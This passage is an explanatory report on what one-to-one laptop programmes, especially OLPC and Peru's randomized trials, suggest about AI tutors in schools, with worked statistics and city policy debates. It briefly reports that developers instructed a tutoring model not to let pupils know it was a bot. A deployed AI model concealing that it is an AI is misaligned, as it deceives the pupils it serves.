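# Lessons from one-to-one laptop programmes for deploying AI tutors in schools

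## What one-to-one programmes and AI tutors are, and how their effects are measured

A one-to-one programme gives every pupil in a school, district or country a personal laptop or tablet. Governments began to run large programmes of this kind in the early 2000s, hoping for better lessons, higher test scores and school leavers who were comfortable with computers. Researchers who later compared pupils with and without the devices mostly found small effects on learning, or none, and occasionally harm. Schools have since begun to offer pupils AI tutors, which are chat or voice systems built on a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to write fluent replies). The tutors are set up to help pupils learn, usually by giving hints and asking questions instead of supplying finished answers. The dispute over whether their effects will be similarly limited is about schools as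 well as software.

### How the laptops spread

The best-known early scheme began in the US state of Maine, where Governor Angus King proposed in 2000 to give every seventh-grader a laptop. Edutopia's *A Computer for Every Lap* quotes him as saying that no idea had as much potential for "leapfrogging the other states". According to the Maine Department of Education's *MLTI History*, Seymour Papert, an MIT computer scientist who saw computers as a new way for children to learn, persuaded King that nothing short of one device per pupil would transform schools. A one-off budget surplus made the plan affordable, and more than 17,000 devices reached pupils and teachers in grades 7 and 8 in the first year, which began in September 2002. In 2009 the state ordered over 70,000 MacBooks for grades 7 to 12.

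Schools stayed in charge of programmes like Maine's. Warschauer and Ames (2010), in *Can One Laptop per Child Save the World's Poor?*, described the usual pattern, in which the school owns and repairs the laptops, teachers get training, the curriculum changes too, and the laptops arrive in stages with evaluation along the way.

Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of MIT's Media Lab and a long-time colleague of Seymour Papert, announced One Laptop per Child (OLPC) at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2005. He promised a $100 laptop for the children of poor countries. In an essay of that year, which the magazine Innovate reprinted as *One Laptop per Child* (2006), he set the goal of one laptop for each of the world's billion or more schoolchildren. He argued that at least half the price of an ordinary laptop covers sales, marketing, distribution and profit, and that a non-profit selling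 to governments at cost could eliminate those expenses. A cheaper screen and lean, free software would provide the remaining savings.

The laptop, called the XO, never got down to $100. Governments paid close to $200, according to *Technology and Child Development*, a 2012 study of OLPC in Peru by Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues. The list price of $199 did not include teacher training, maintenance or support, according to the 2009 article *One Laptop Per Child*. Negroponte had forecast 100 to 150 million laptops by 2008, but Warschauer and Ames counted only about 1.5 million delivered or on order by August 2010.

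OLPC asked governments to accept five principles: children own their laptops, the programme serves ages six to twelve, every child and teacher gets a laptop, the laptops connect to each other or to the internet, and the software is free and open source. None of these principles concerns lessons, and Cristia and colleagues found little on OLPC's website about how teachers should use the laptops in class.

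This was deliberate. Papert expected children to teach themselves and one another, as millions of adults had learned to use a computer without a teacher. Negroponte thought teacher training was of limited use in places where, he said, as many as a third of teachers never turned up. He also rejected pilots and control groups, arguing that nobody would have run a controlled trial of electricity before wiring a village. He took the idea furthest in Ethiopia, where his team gave tablets to children in two villages that had no school, without any instruction, to see if they could learn to read. "We learned that kids learn a great deal by themselves", he wrote of OLPC in MIT Technology Review's *EmTech Preview* (2012), adding that the open question was how much.

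OLPC supplied only a minority of the laptops that governments bought in these years. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 20 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean gave nearly 10 million laptops to public school pupils between 2006 and 2012. Negroponte counted 2.5 million of OLPC's XO laptops worldwide in 2012. The two largest OLPC deployments were in Peru, with 902,000 laptops, and Uruguay, with 585,000, but Argentina alone had committed to three million machines for secondary schools. Evidence on OLPC therefore applies most directly to hands-off programmes, and less securely to those that give teachers more support.

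The programmes also differed in their aims. Severin and Capota (2011), in *One-to-One Laptop Programs in Latin America and the Caribbean*, sorted these into economic aims (a workforce that can use computers), social aims (closing the gap in access between rich and poor) and educational aims (better teaching and learning). They criticised governments for launching programmes as educational projects and then judging them by social indicators. They also named two other motives, the political appeal of a visible quick fix and pressure from vendors. A laptop programme can therefore fail to raise test scores and still do what some of its backers wanted, which was to put computers in homes that had none.

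In the United States, giving every pupil a device became normal gradually during the 2010s, then quickly during the pandemic, when remote teaching left districts little choice. Neither the iPad nor the Chromebook existed at the start of 2010, but by 2016 half of schools had given pupils their own devices (Coffey, 2026, *Logged In, Tuned Out*). In an EdWeek Research Center survey, about two-thirds of district leaders recalled having a device for every middle and high school pupil before the pandemic, and about 40 percent recalled having one for every elementary pupil. By March 2021, 90 percent reported having one for every middle and high school pupil and 84 percent for every elementary pupil (Bushweller, 2022, *What the Massive Shift to 1-to-1 Computing Means for Schools, in Charts*). Other governments also bought devices in bulk. The Dominican Republic distributed 1.5 million in 2020–2022,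 Kenya 1.2 million and Peru 1 million.

In the 2024–25 school year, 88 percent of US public schools still ran a one-to-one programme, according to *More than Half of Public School Leaders Say Cell Phones Hurt Academic* (2025), a release from NCES, the federal education statistics agency. But fewer than half of those schools let pupils take the device home on both school days and weekends. Where every pupil already has a device and a login, a district can give everyone an AI tutor without distributing new hardware.

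### What an AI tutor does

In a session with an AI tutor, the pupil types or speaks a question or an attempted answer. The software sends this to a language model, along with hidden instructions from the developers (the "system prompt"), the conversation so far and often some facts about the pupil. The model writes a reply, the pupil responds, and the process repeats.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British classroom trial of LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, inside the maths platform Eedi. Before every call to the model, Eedi updated a template with the pupil's current activity, the misconception it had diagnosed and a prediction of the pupil's performance. In standing instructions, the developers told the model to use a "clipped, Socratic style" and short sentences, to address that particular misconception, and not to let pupils know that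 it was a bot.

Suppose a pupil adds 1/3 and 1/4 and gets 2/7. A tutor with such a prompt might ask whether 2/7 is larger or smaller than 1/3. It is smaller, so it cannot be the sum of 1/3 and another positive number, and the pupil may notice this. If the pupil instead writes back "but you add the tops and the bottoms", the tutor can address that misconception in its next reply.

Computer-assisted learning software, which preceded AI tutors, uses exercises and hints written in advance. If a student wrongly answered 2/7, it would mark the answer wrong and show a first hint, then a second. Good programs adapt by choosing which exercise comes next, but they cannot respond to a sentence their authors did not foresee. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) compares "static" hints, fixed beforehand, with "dynamic" hints that respond to the learner's progress.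 In practice, the two kinds of product overlap. For example, the non-profit Khan Academy offers its AI tutor, Khanmigo, alongside a large stock of conventional practice exercises.

A language model's flexibility means it can do the whole exercise for the pupil, whereas software with fixed hints reveals only what its designers chose to include. In the student conversations behind *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026), more than half of the model's replies contained a complete solution to the task and another 40 percent a detailed explanation. Prompts, hints and minimal replies together made up fewer than 5 percent. Whether a chatbot is a tutor in any useful sense therefore depends on how its developers set it up and whether that set-up holds when a pupil pushes for the answer.

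### From delivery to learning

Laptops and AI tutors can be expected to improve learning only if the same sequence of events happens first. The tool has to arrive in working order, and pupils have to use it for schoolwork. As a result, either teaching has to change or pupils have to practise differently, for example by attempting more problems, getting quicker feedback, or getting help when they are confused.

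A programme can fail at any of these points. The US government bought 8,080 XOs for Iraq, and none reached a child. Where the laptops did arrive, Morgan Ames, who studied OLPC in the field, found that almost no children cared about its learning software. Those who used the laptop at all "pursued their own interests with it", she said in *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'* (2019), on Henry Jenkins's blog. In rural Peru, pupils got laptops and used them, but lessons barely changed and maths and language scores stayed the same. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal attribute the frequent disappointments of computer-assisted learning at scale to schools' difficulties with set-up, timetables and competing demands, which leave pupils using the software little or badly.

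Pupils may use an AI tutor constantly, on the right exercise, and learn little because the model does the reasoning for them. A laptop alone could hardly cause this problem. *Dosage* (how much a pupil used a tool, in minutes, sessions or messages) therefore cannot be used as a measure of learning.

### How researchers measure the effect

Tests use different scales, so researchers express effects in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread around the average. If a test has an average of 500 and an SD of 100, a programme that adds 10 points has an effect of 0.1 SD, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

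It is harder to know what pupils would have scored without the programme. They learn something every year anyway, and schools that buy new technology may differ from schools that do not. A randomized trial deals with this by using a lottery to decide who gets the tool. In a *cluster-randomized trial*, the lottery draws whole schools, grades or classes, because programmes usually reach whole groups and because classmates share devices, teachers and answers. For example, *AI-Powered Tutoring*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a plan to randomly assign one or two grades in each school to use Khanmigo and compare them with other grades.

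Drawing groups costs precision. Pupils in one school resemble each other, so the fiftieth pupil there adds less information than the first pupil of a new school. The standard correction divides the number of pupils by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of pupils tested per school and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. With 50 pupils per school and $\rho = 0.15$ the divisor is 8.35. A trial with 5,000 pupils in 100 schools then carries about as much information as a simple lottery among 600 unrelated pupils.

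Researchers often have no lottery to study, so they use *quasi-experiments*, which infer cause from the way a programme was rolled out. The most common is *difference-in-differences*. In an invented example, a district hands out laptops and its average score rises by 15 points, from 480 to 495, while a neighbouring district without laptops gains 9 points, from 500 to 509. Researchers would attribute the 6-point difference to the laptops, an effect of 0.06 SD on a test with an SD of 100. The districts can start with different scores, but the method assumes that both would have gained the same without laptops. A new reading curriculum that came in with the laptops would violate this assumption. Researchers check whether the two districts' scores moved in parallel in earlier years. Parallel trends would support the assumption but could not prove that it held after the laptops arrived.

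Not everyone who gets a tool uses it. The *intent-to-treat effect* is the average effect on all pupils assigned to the programme, users or not. The *effect on participants* scales it up to those who took part. Suppose a trial assigns 100 pupils to an AI tutor, 60 of them use it, no pupil in the comparison group does, and the average effect across all 100 is 0.06 SD. The total gain is 100 × 0.06 = 6 SD. If it all went to the 60 users, each gained 0.10 on average:

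$$\frac{0.06}{0.60} = 0.10.$$

The division assumes that assignment had no effect on the 40 who did not take part. If their teacher saw from the tutor's reports where the class was stuck and retaught the topic, raising their scores by 0.03 SD each, they would account for 1.2 of the 6, and the users' true gain would be 0.08 SD. The cut-off for "taking part" causes the same problem, because pupils just below it may also have learned something.

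The intent-to-treat effect and the effect on participants are useful for different decisions. A district buying a tutor for all its pupils should expect something like the intent-to-treat effect, since some of them will never log in. The effect on participants shows what the tool might do if the school got its pupils to use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports both effects for a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They were 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year for all assigned pupils and 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation.

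Researchers report the margin of error of each such estimate as a 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. A *null result* is an estimate whose interval includes zero, and it is more informative when the interval is narrow. An estimate of 0.02 SD with a standard error of 0.05 has an interval from −0.08 to 0.12, so a worthwhile gain remains possible. With a standard error of 0.015, the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.05, which rules out a large gain. In Peru's long follow-up, which was similarly precise, Cueto and colleagues could rule out gains above 0.05 SD in maths and 0.03 SD in reading.

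The measured effect also depends on the comparison group. Under a *usual-practice control*, the other pupils carry on with whatever teaching and software their schools already use, which today may include a lot of software. Khan Academy made this point about the Tennessee trial, where the comparison pupils used other educational software. On its account, the 0.14 SD can be read as the gain over those alternatives. A laptop trial in a village with hardly any computers comes closer to measuring the gain over having no technology.

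Finally, a pupil who writes an essay or solves equations with an AI tutor open will often do better than one without it, but the score mixes the pupil's ability with the model's. An *unassisted test*, which pupils take without the tool, separates the two. This distinction rarely mattered in laptop studies, because a laptop with a word processor and a calculator could not do the exam for the pupil.

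## Three views on whether AI tutors will repeat the laptop results

People debating AI tutors largely accept that most laptop programmes did little for test scores, but they disagree about why, and each explanation leads to a different policy. If laptops failed because they came without teaching, schools should give pupils an AI tutor that teaches. If they failed because schools never reorganised lessons around them, timetables and teachers matter more than the quality of the AI model. If the mistake was buying millions of laptops before testing them, pupils should go without AI until it has been tested. American districts have already taken opposite approaches. Miami-Dade has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high school pupils, while New York City and Los Angeles have restricted pupils' use, according to *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) by Accelerate, which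 commissions evaluations of such tools.

### A tutor supplies the teaching that laptops lacked

In a 2023 TED talk, Khan Academy founder Sal Khan promised every pupil "an artificially intelligent but amazing personal tutor", according to WSB-TV's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, a reprinted interview with the news site Chalkbeat. A teacher with 30 pupils cannot sit next to each one and catch mistakes as they happen, Khan wrote in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*. Laptops alone don't solve this problem, because a pupil who adds fractions wrongly has to realise that something is wrong before looking up the rule. A tutor built into the exercise can see the mistake and ask about it. Khan therefore doesn't see the laptop years as a case against technology in general. "The answer isn't to take away the laptops", he wrote,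 but to give pupils tools that support learning.

After Khan published a book on the subject in 2024, John Bailey and John Warner argued for and against his case in *AI Tutors*. Bailey, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, conceded that teachers had heard promises of personalised learning for decades and seen little come of them. He thinks AI is different because people had to interpret and apply the information they got from books and the internet, whereas a language model also offers the expertise to apply it. Warner, a newspaper columnist, replied with a history of failed teaching machines going back to the 1920s. He thinks the only new thing about Khanmigo is that it can compose a reply to what a pupil types. Bailey agrees about the failures, so the history alone cannot settle their disagreement, which is over whether replying to a pupil's own words is a small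 improvement or what earlier machines lacked.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study from Nigeria, adds an argument about cost. It begins with a controversial 1984 finding by Benjamin Bloom, who reported that pupils with a personal tutor outscored pupils in ordinary classes by two standard deviations, enough to take an average pupil to about the 98th percentile. Hardly any school system can pay for that many tutors. Older adaptive software was cheaper, but it needed licences and large banks of exercises. The World Bank team used a free, off-the-shelf chatbot with prompts that teachers gave out.

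Bailey puts the cost of Rori, a maths tutor in Ghana that runs on WhatsApp, at about $5 per pupil, a small fraction of the price of an OLPC laptop. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Impact of an AI-Math Tutor in Ghana* (2024), virtual tutors are extremely cost-effective when they work, but the lack of computers and fast, reliable internet has been a major obstacle in poorer countries. A tutor that works on a phone partly avoids this problem.

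A low-cost AI tutor is poor value if pupils use it to get answers. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, responded to this worry with records from a Google trial, in which the tutoring mode asked guiding questions in 76 percent of its messages and gave a direct solution in about 2 percent. He described the AI as a partner that extends teachers' reach. The trial team gave teachers more explicit credit in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), writing that the intervention "is not a technological fix" and that the teachers' work was as essential as the software. Teachers planned the lessons and led the discussions, so the trial cannot show what the tutor would have achieved without them.

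Khan has moved in the same direction. He acknowledged that the first version of Khanmigo changed learning less than he had hoped, and told Chalkbeat that for many pupils it was a "non-event" because they hardly used it. Part of his remedy is a change to the software, which now prompts pupils to explain how they reached an answer instead of waiting for them to ask for help. But he also called "investing in the human systems" the biggest lever, which is close to what many of his critics believe.

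### Schools decide the result, whatever the software

Middle school pupils in the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo rarely used the tutor when they had the choice, which Chalkbeat summarised as "If you build it, they may not use it". In Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low's results, a full year of active participation produced about twice the average gain across all assigned pupils. If reluctant pupils gained as much as willing ones, getting every pupil to take part would therefore help about as much as doubling the tutor's effect on its existing users. A better model would not fix the set-up and timetabling problems that Oreopoulos, writing with other colleagues, blames for the poor record of practice software.

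Another obstacle is that "students aren't great at asking questions well", as Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, told Chalkbeat. A chatbot that waits for questions is most useful to pupils who already know what they don't understand.

Olsen and Thomas (2026), in *Will AI in education succeed?*, a Brookings Institution article, apply this reasoning to laptops. They attribute the absence of learning gains in Peru to missing electricity, connectivity, teacher capacity and links to the curriculum, not to the hardware. They also cite practice software in the Indian state of Gujarat, which lowered scores when it replaced time with a teacher, while the same software raised scores when pupils used it outside school hours. For AI, they conclude, the question is "not whether the model is good enough to teach alone" but whether the school is organised enough to use it alongside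 teaching. AI also requires more of a school than an offline laptop did, and in 2022 only about 40 percent of the world's primary schools had internet access.

*Rethinking African edtech*, an opinion piece in TechCabal, argues that "AI is fast becoming the new $100 laptop" and that a low price achieves nothing if nobody uses the product or pays for it.

Olsen and Thomas count the Nigerian and Ghanaian trials as evidence for their side because they say teachers stayed involved in both. That is a fair description of Nigeria, where teachers opened each session with a prompt and then walked round the room keeping pupils on task. It fits Ghana less well, since De Simone and colleagues say pupils there studied independently with Rori.

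Justin Reich, who directs the Teaching Systems Lab at MIT, bases his view on the record of educational software. In *Why schools keep losing the technology bet*, Piper (2026) quotes his reaction to a large study in which typical use of Khan Academy raised maths scores by 0.03 SD. If 20 years and more than $100 million of development produce a gain of that size, he asked, "what can we expect from other edtech products?" The figure comes from practice problems, so it does not measure what a tutor can do by responding to a pupil's reasoning. It is better evidence of how little use ordinary schools make of good software, and AI tutors will be used in the same schools.

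In *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, a chapter from Stanford's SCALE research initiative, Barnard, Fesler and Loeb propose a way to judge AI tools without waiting for a trial of each one. Products change so fast that by the time researchers publish a trial, the product may be quite different from the version they tested. Knowledge of what helps pupils stays useful for longer, and it supports personalised instruction, complex problems, substantive discussion and sustained relationships with teachers. Barnard and colleagues would ask whether a tool gives more pupils more of these experiences. By that standard, an AI tutor that explains things very well could still be a bad purchase if a school cut class discussion to make room for it.

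### Pupils should wait for evidence that AI helps

Barnard and colleagues also provide the most useful number for people who want to keep generative AI out of pupils' hands for now. They cite a review that identified more than 800 relevant papers but only 20 high-quality causal studies, none of which tested a pupil-facing tool in American schools. (The count does not include the Tennessee trial.)

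New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, made the same point when he announced his city's restrictions on 2 September 2026. He said he had "yet to see a study" showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school pupils, apart from research by companies that stand to profit (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). That is a little too sweeping, because the Tennessee trial found a small gain in middle schools. But the Sierra Leone and Nigeria results don't contradict him, because the much larger gain in Sierra Leone, also in grades 7 and 8, came from a trial that Google ran on its own product, and the pupils in the World Bank's Nigerian study were about 15.

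Kamar Samuels, the city's schools chancellor, gave a reason that would apply even to an accurate and popular tutor. He said children learn by wrestling with hard problems, getting them wrong and trying again: "That struggle isn't a flaw in the system — it is learning." If he is right, a tutor that removes the struggle does more harm the more pupils use it.

Other speakers appealed to experience. Rita Joseph, a council member and former teacher, recalled the mistakes schools made with earlier classroom technology "when we moved too fast". State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former maths teacher, said that New York had more than a decade of research on smartphones before it banned them from schools, and that he was glad not to wait as long over AI. These politicians want evidence before schools adopt AI, whereas Nicholas Negroponte refused to run pilots before sending out OLPC's laptops.

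#### New York City

For the 2026–27 school year, New York City has barred software with pupil-facing generative AI in classes from 2-K (for two-year-olds) up to eighth grade. The rule affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the system, according to the Mayor's Office in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city is switching off the AI parts of more than 38 previously allowed programs, including the reading tutor Amira, and dropping any program whose AI it cannot switch off. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, judged that such a ban would be very difficult to carry out because companies are building AI into so many digital tools.

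High schools may run five pilots, for at most 50,000 pupils and under a teacher's direct supervision. One of them, Edia, coaches pupils through maths problems in class for no more than 20 minutes a week. The city makes exceptions for assistive technology, pupils learning English and career courses such as computer science. It bans companion chatbots in every grade. Teachers may use AI to plan lessons but not to mark work.

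*A Note from Chancellor Samuels* gives two main reasons. Generative AI makes it easier for pupils "to bypass thinking they need to do themselves", and in the younger grades it can get in the way of human contact and hands-on learning.

A coalition of pupils, parents, teachers and experts will recommend in April 2027 what should follow. It may have little evidence to draw on. The pilots run only in high schools, so they will produce no results for the age group the ban covers. Samuels himself describes the evaluation plan for the pilots as limited, and the city's software review currently checks privacy and security, not whether pupils learn.

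#### Los Angeles

Los Angeles went further on the same day. Administrators told a school board committee that filtering software now blocked all generative AI on district laptops and tablets, for an estimated 378,000 pupils in every grade. LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* reports that pupils aged 13 and over could previously use AI tools under supervision after a lesson in digital citizenship. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) says the administrators acted on their own authority, in the spirit of the board's June vote to limit screen time, and that the news surprised board members. Teachers may still use AI on district devices. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restriction would apply while the district reviewed instructional use and safeguards.

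The district's reasons are clearer in its screen-time documents, because the AI block is part of a wider retreat from one-to-one laptops. In LAUSD's *L.A. Unified Board Approves Board Member Nick Melvoin's Resolution*, Melvoin recalled that schools had shelved screen-time limits during the pandemic to get a device to every child, and said they now needed to "recalibrate". The resulting policy ends the use of district devices up to first grade, sets time limits for older pupils and requires parents to opt in before a child takes a device home. LAist reported in *New LAUSD screen time rules* that the district's research analysts had found that access to a device does not improve results without adult supervision and engagement. Olsen and Thomas drew a similar lesson from Peru, but they want schools to support technology better, whereas Los Angeles chose to use less of it.

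#### How long, and for whom

Both cities banned ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and relaxed their bans within months. A reversal would be harder now because parents and teachers have organised, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) describes in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. New York's campaigners had asked for a two-year moratorium. Chicago school board candidates are signing a pledge for a three-year one, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), and Fairplay, the campaign group that published *Welcoming LA Schools' Ban on Student GenAI Use on School Devices* (2026), wants five years.

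Khan calls such bans "a velvet rope disguised as caution tape", because families with time and money will find tutoring at home anyway. The Los Angeles rules partly support him, since a pupil with a personal laptop can use any chatbot at home by staying out of the school account, while a pupil whose only computer belongs to the district cannot. How much the second pupil loses depends on how the first uses the chatbot. If it mostly supplies finished answers, the pupil without it may be better off.

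### The questions that divide them

The oldest disagreement is about why laptops failed. If Khan is right, laptops with good teaching software should do clearly better than laptops without it. Olsen and Thomas's explanation implies that the same software should help in some schools and fail in others, depending on the timetable and the teacher.

The two best-known AI results seem to conflict on whether pupils will use AI tutors. Khanmigo went largely unused in Tennessee, while 69 percent of pupils in Sierra Leone reached Google's target of 12 hours on Gemini. But teachers in Sierra Leone had set aside maths lessons for Gemini, so the difference may be due more to that lesson time than to the software.

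Samuels's objection raises the question of whether pupils retain what they learn once the tutor is gone. Google's count of guiding questions describes how its tutor behaves, so answering that question requires testing pupils without the tutor.

Khan also expects AI tutors to narrow the gap between rich and poor pupils. Early evidence casts some doubt on this, because in both Nigeria and Sierra Leone, pupils who started with better results gained more.

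Finally, it is unclear whether the results hold at scale. De Simone and colleagues ran their programme for six weeks in nine schools, with trained teachers and monitors who tracked each session. Google's trial lasted eight weeks in 12 schools. Reich's 0.03 SD came from a mature product in ordinary use. A government planning for a million pupils has to decide which of these results to base its budget on.

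## Peru's randomized trial and its ten-year follow-up

Peru bought more OLPC laptops than any other country, and researchers studied them more thoroughly there than anywhere else. In 2009 a lottery decided which of several hundred poor rural schools would get laptops. One study based on that lottery tested pupils after 15 months, and another followed a different set of schools for ten years.

### The first trial and how to read its null result

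Cristia and colleagues (2012, published in a journal in 2017) studied schools that had on average about 65 pupils and three or four teachers. Nearly all taught several grades in one room. Only about one in 18 second-graders reached the national standard in maths, and a similar share did in language. The lottery gave laptops to 209 of the schools and left 110 as a comparison group. Most of the laptops arrived around August 2009, and the team tested about 4,100 pupils in October and November 2010.

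Every school that won the lottery received its laptops, and by the time of the tests these schools had 1.18 computers per pupil, against 0.12 in the comparison schools. In the winning schools, 82 percent of pupils had used a computer at school in the previous week, against 26 percent in the comparison schools. Yet the effect on the average of maths and language scores was 0.003 SD, with a standard error of 0.055.

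The 95 percent confidence interval shows how large a gain the trial could have missed:

$$0.003 \pm 1.96 \times 0.055 = 0.003 \pm 0.108$$

The confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.11 SD. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with a programme that moved the average pupil from the 50th percentile to beyond the 54th, but they are compatible with a smaller gain. The effect that Oreopoulos and Low found for Khanmigo in Tennessee, 0.06 to 0.08 SD for all assigned pupils, falls inside the interval, so this trial alone cannot show that laptops did worse than an AI tutor. The intervals for the separate subjects are wider, and the one for maths reaches 0.17 SD.

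The trial was less precise than 4,100 pupils might suggest because pupils in the same village school had very similar scores. Cristia and colleagues put the share of variation lying between schools at about 0.40. With 13 pupils tested per school, the correction for group lotteries divides the sample by 1 + 12 × 0.40 = 5.8, which leaves the equivalent of roughly 700 unrelated pupils. (The true figure is somewhat higher, because the team tested three age groups in each school, and pupils in different grades resemble each other less.)

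Whether a gain of 0.05 SD would have been worthwhile depends on the price of the laptops. Each cost a little under half of the roughly $438 that Peru spent per primary pupil in 2008.

One group, sixth-graders, scored 0.2 SD higher in maths with laptops, while second-graders with laptops scored slightly lower than their counterparts. The team warned against making much of the sixth-grade result, because splitting a sample into enough groups will produce an effect in one of them by chance. In a 2013 survey of other schools from the same lottery, fifth- and sixth-graders with laptops were 0.06 SD ahead in maths, well within the margin of error, which weakly supports the warning.

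### What pupils did with the laptops

The ministry had loaded each laptop with 39 applications, including a word processor, a calculator, a paint program, puzzles such as Sudoku and Tetris, software for making music, three programming environments and parts of Wikipedia. None of them taught the maths or language curriculum, and teachers had no clear instructions about which application suited which lesson.

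Each laptop logged its last four sessions, and the team copied the logs for about three-quarters of the pupils. Almost half of these pupils had started four or more sessions in the previous week, and the average session lasted 40 minutes. Most use was on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 1 p.m., when school was open. Games accounted for 18 percent of the applications that pupils opened, the word processor for 15 percent, music for 14 percent, and programming, probably the use closest to Seymour Papert's hopes, for 5 percent.

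A word processor can be useful in a language lesson if the teacher plans the lesson around it. Apparently few did. A separate qualitative evaluation, which Cristia and colleagues cite, found at best modest changes in how teachers taught. About 70 percent of the teachers in laptop schools had attended a 40-hour course on using the machines in class. When the team compared the progress of those teachers' pupils with that of pupils in schools without the programme, it found no advantage. (The lottery did not decide which teachers attended, so this comparison is weaker than the main one.)

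The laptops also came with about 200 e-books, a large addition in villages where only a quarter of pupils had more than five books at home. Pupils with laptops reported having read three of the e-books on average, and they were no more likely than other pupils to have read a book in the previous week. The laptops did not change attendance, motivation or time spent on homework.

National policy allowed pupils to take the laptops home, but the government would not replace one that was stolen or badly damaged. Some head teachers therefore kept the laptops at school, and some parents preferred this because they believed they would have to pay for any loss. Only about 40 percent of pupils had used a computer at home in the week before the survey. The risk was smaller than head teachers and parents feared, since 13 percent of the laptops broke down at some point, about half of those were repaired,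 and 0.3 percent were stolen.

### Would home use or the internet have helped?

A defender of OLPC could fairly object that Peru did not carry out the programme as its founders intended. Children were meant to own their laptops and use them online, but many could not take them home and almost none of the schools had internet access.

Cristia and colleagues tried to address the point about home use by assuming that the entire effect came from the 40 percent of pupils who used the laptops at home. Dividing the overall effect by 0.4 gives an effect of about 0.01 SD for those pupils, with a standard error of 0.14. They concluded that large gains were unlikely even if every child had taken a laptop home. That seems too confident, because the interval around this estimate runs from −0.26 to 0.28 and so excludes very little.

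Two trials in Lima provide a better test. For *Home Computers and Child Outcomes* (2013), Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues held public lotteries in the classrooms of 14 low-scoring primary schools, with four laptops as prizes in each class. They gave out about 1,000 of the same OLPC machines for use only at home, with a manual and Saturday training sessions. About five months later, the winners were using a computer at home for 19 more minutes a day than the losers. The largest increases were in games and, to a lesser extent, music.

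The winners scored 0.88 SD higher on a test of operating the OLPC laptop, but no higher on questions about Windows computers and the internet. They were 6 percentage points less likely to have read a book, story or magazine the day before, and teachers were 5 percentage points less likely to rate them as making a strong effort in class. Logs showed that the winners used the laptops less as the months went by. The team did not test maths or reading at this stage.

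A year later, Malamud, Cueto and colleagues (2018), in *Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?*, offered 354 of the laptop winners in grades 3 to 5 free high-speed internet at home. The children also got training and a manual that pointed them to Khan Academy, Wikipedia and the ministry's own educational sites. After five months they scored about 0.3 SD higher on a test of internet skills. By then they were also about 0.2 SD better at using a Windows computer, so some of what they learned on the OLPC machine carried over. In maths and reading they did no better than classmates who had won nothing, and the results ruled out gains above 0.08 SD in maths and 0.13 SD in reading. Despite the manual, the children used the internet more for entertainment than for learning, according to the logs, and use again fell over time.

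However, more than 40 percent of the comparison children in Lima already had internet at home, and the offer raised that share by only about 30 percentage points. If the whole effect came through the children who gained a connection, the trial rules out only maths gains above about 0.27 SD (0.08 ÷ 0.30) for those children. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a policy of handing out laptops and connections than against children using the internet to learn. A city considering such a policy would likewise find that some families had already bought what it was offering.

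### Ten years on

The first trial's schools could not be used for a long follow-up because the government gave laptops to the comparison schools when that study ended in 2011. Cueto and colleagues instead used 531 schools from the original lottery that the first study had left out, 296 with the programme and 235 without. They used government data from the national exam that second-graders sat each year until 2016, the annual school census, and enrolment files that let them follow individual children up to university entrance in 2019.

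Over the eight years of exams, laptop schools scored 0.044 SD lower in maths and 0.056 SD lower in reading, each with a standard error of about 0.045. Neither gap is distinguishable from zero, but the confidence intervals (−0.13 to 0.04 for maths and −0.14 to 0.03 for reading) rule out gains as large as Khanmigo's in Tennessee, at least for young children in schools like these.

From 2011 the government also sent some laptops to the comparison schools, which had about 0.4 OLPC laptops per pupil by 2019. The laptop schools had fewer working machines from 2014 onwards, as some broke or went missing. These changes narrowed the gap between the two groups, but it still averaged about 0.87 laptops per pupil in the exam years. If any benefit were proportional to that gap, the largest maths gain consistent with the data would rise from 0.05 SD to about 0.05 ÷ 0.87 = 0.06 SD. This adjustment may be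 too small, since a class can share a few machines. But the estimates were already negative in 2009 and 2010, when the comparison schools had almost no OLPC laptops.

Another weakness is that the number of schools covered by the exam fell from 380 of the 531 in 2012 to 220 in 2016. Laptop schools were no more likely to drop out than the others, and the results hardly changed when the team left out the last years.

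In eighth grade, children who had been in the laptop schools scored about the same as those in the control schools. They were 0.03 SD ahead in maths and 0.01 SD behind in reading.

#### The negative results

Some findings in the follow-up look negative. The share of pupils moving up a grade each year was 1 percentage point lower in laptop schools, from a base of 87 percent. The share finishing on time was 2.2 points lower for primary school and 3.1 points lower for secondary school, although just as many pupils completed primary school in the end.

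These results need care because the team looked at so many outcomes. It had seven measures of how far children got in school, from finishing primary on time to enrolling at university. Suppose the laptops affected none of them and the seven were independent of one another. The chance that at least one would still pass the usual 5 percent test is

$$1 - 0.95^7 \approx 0.30.$$

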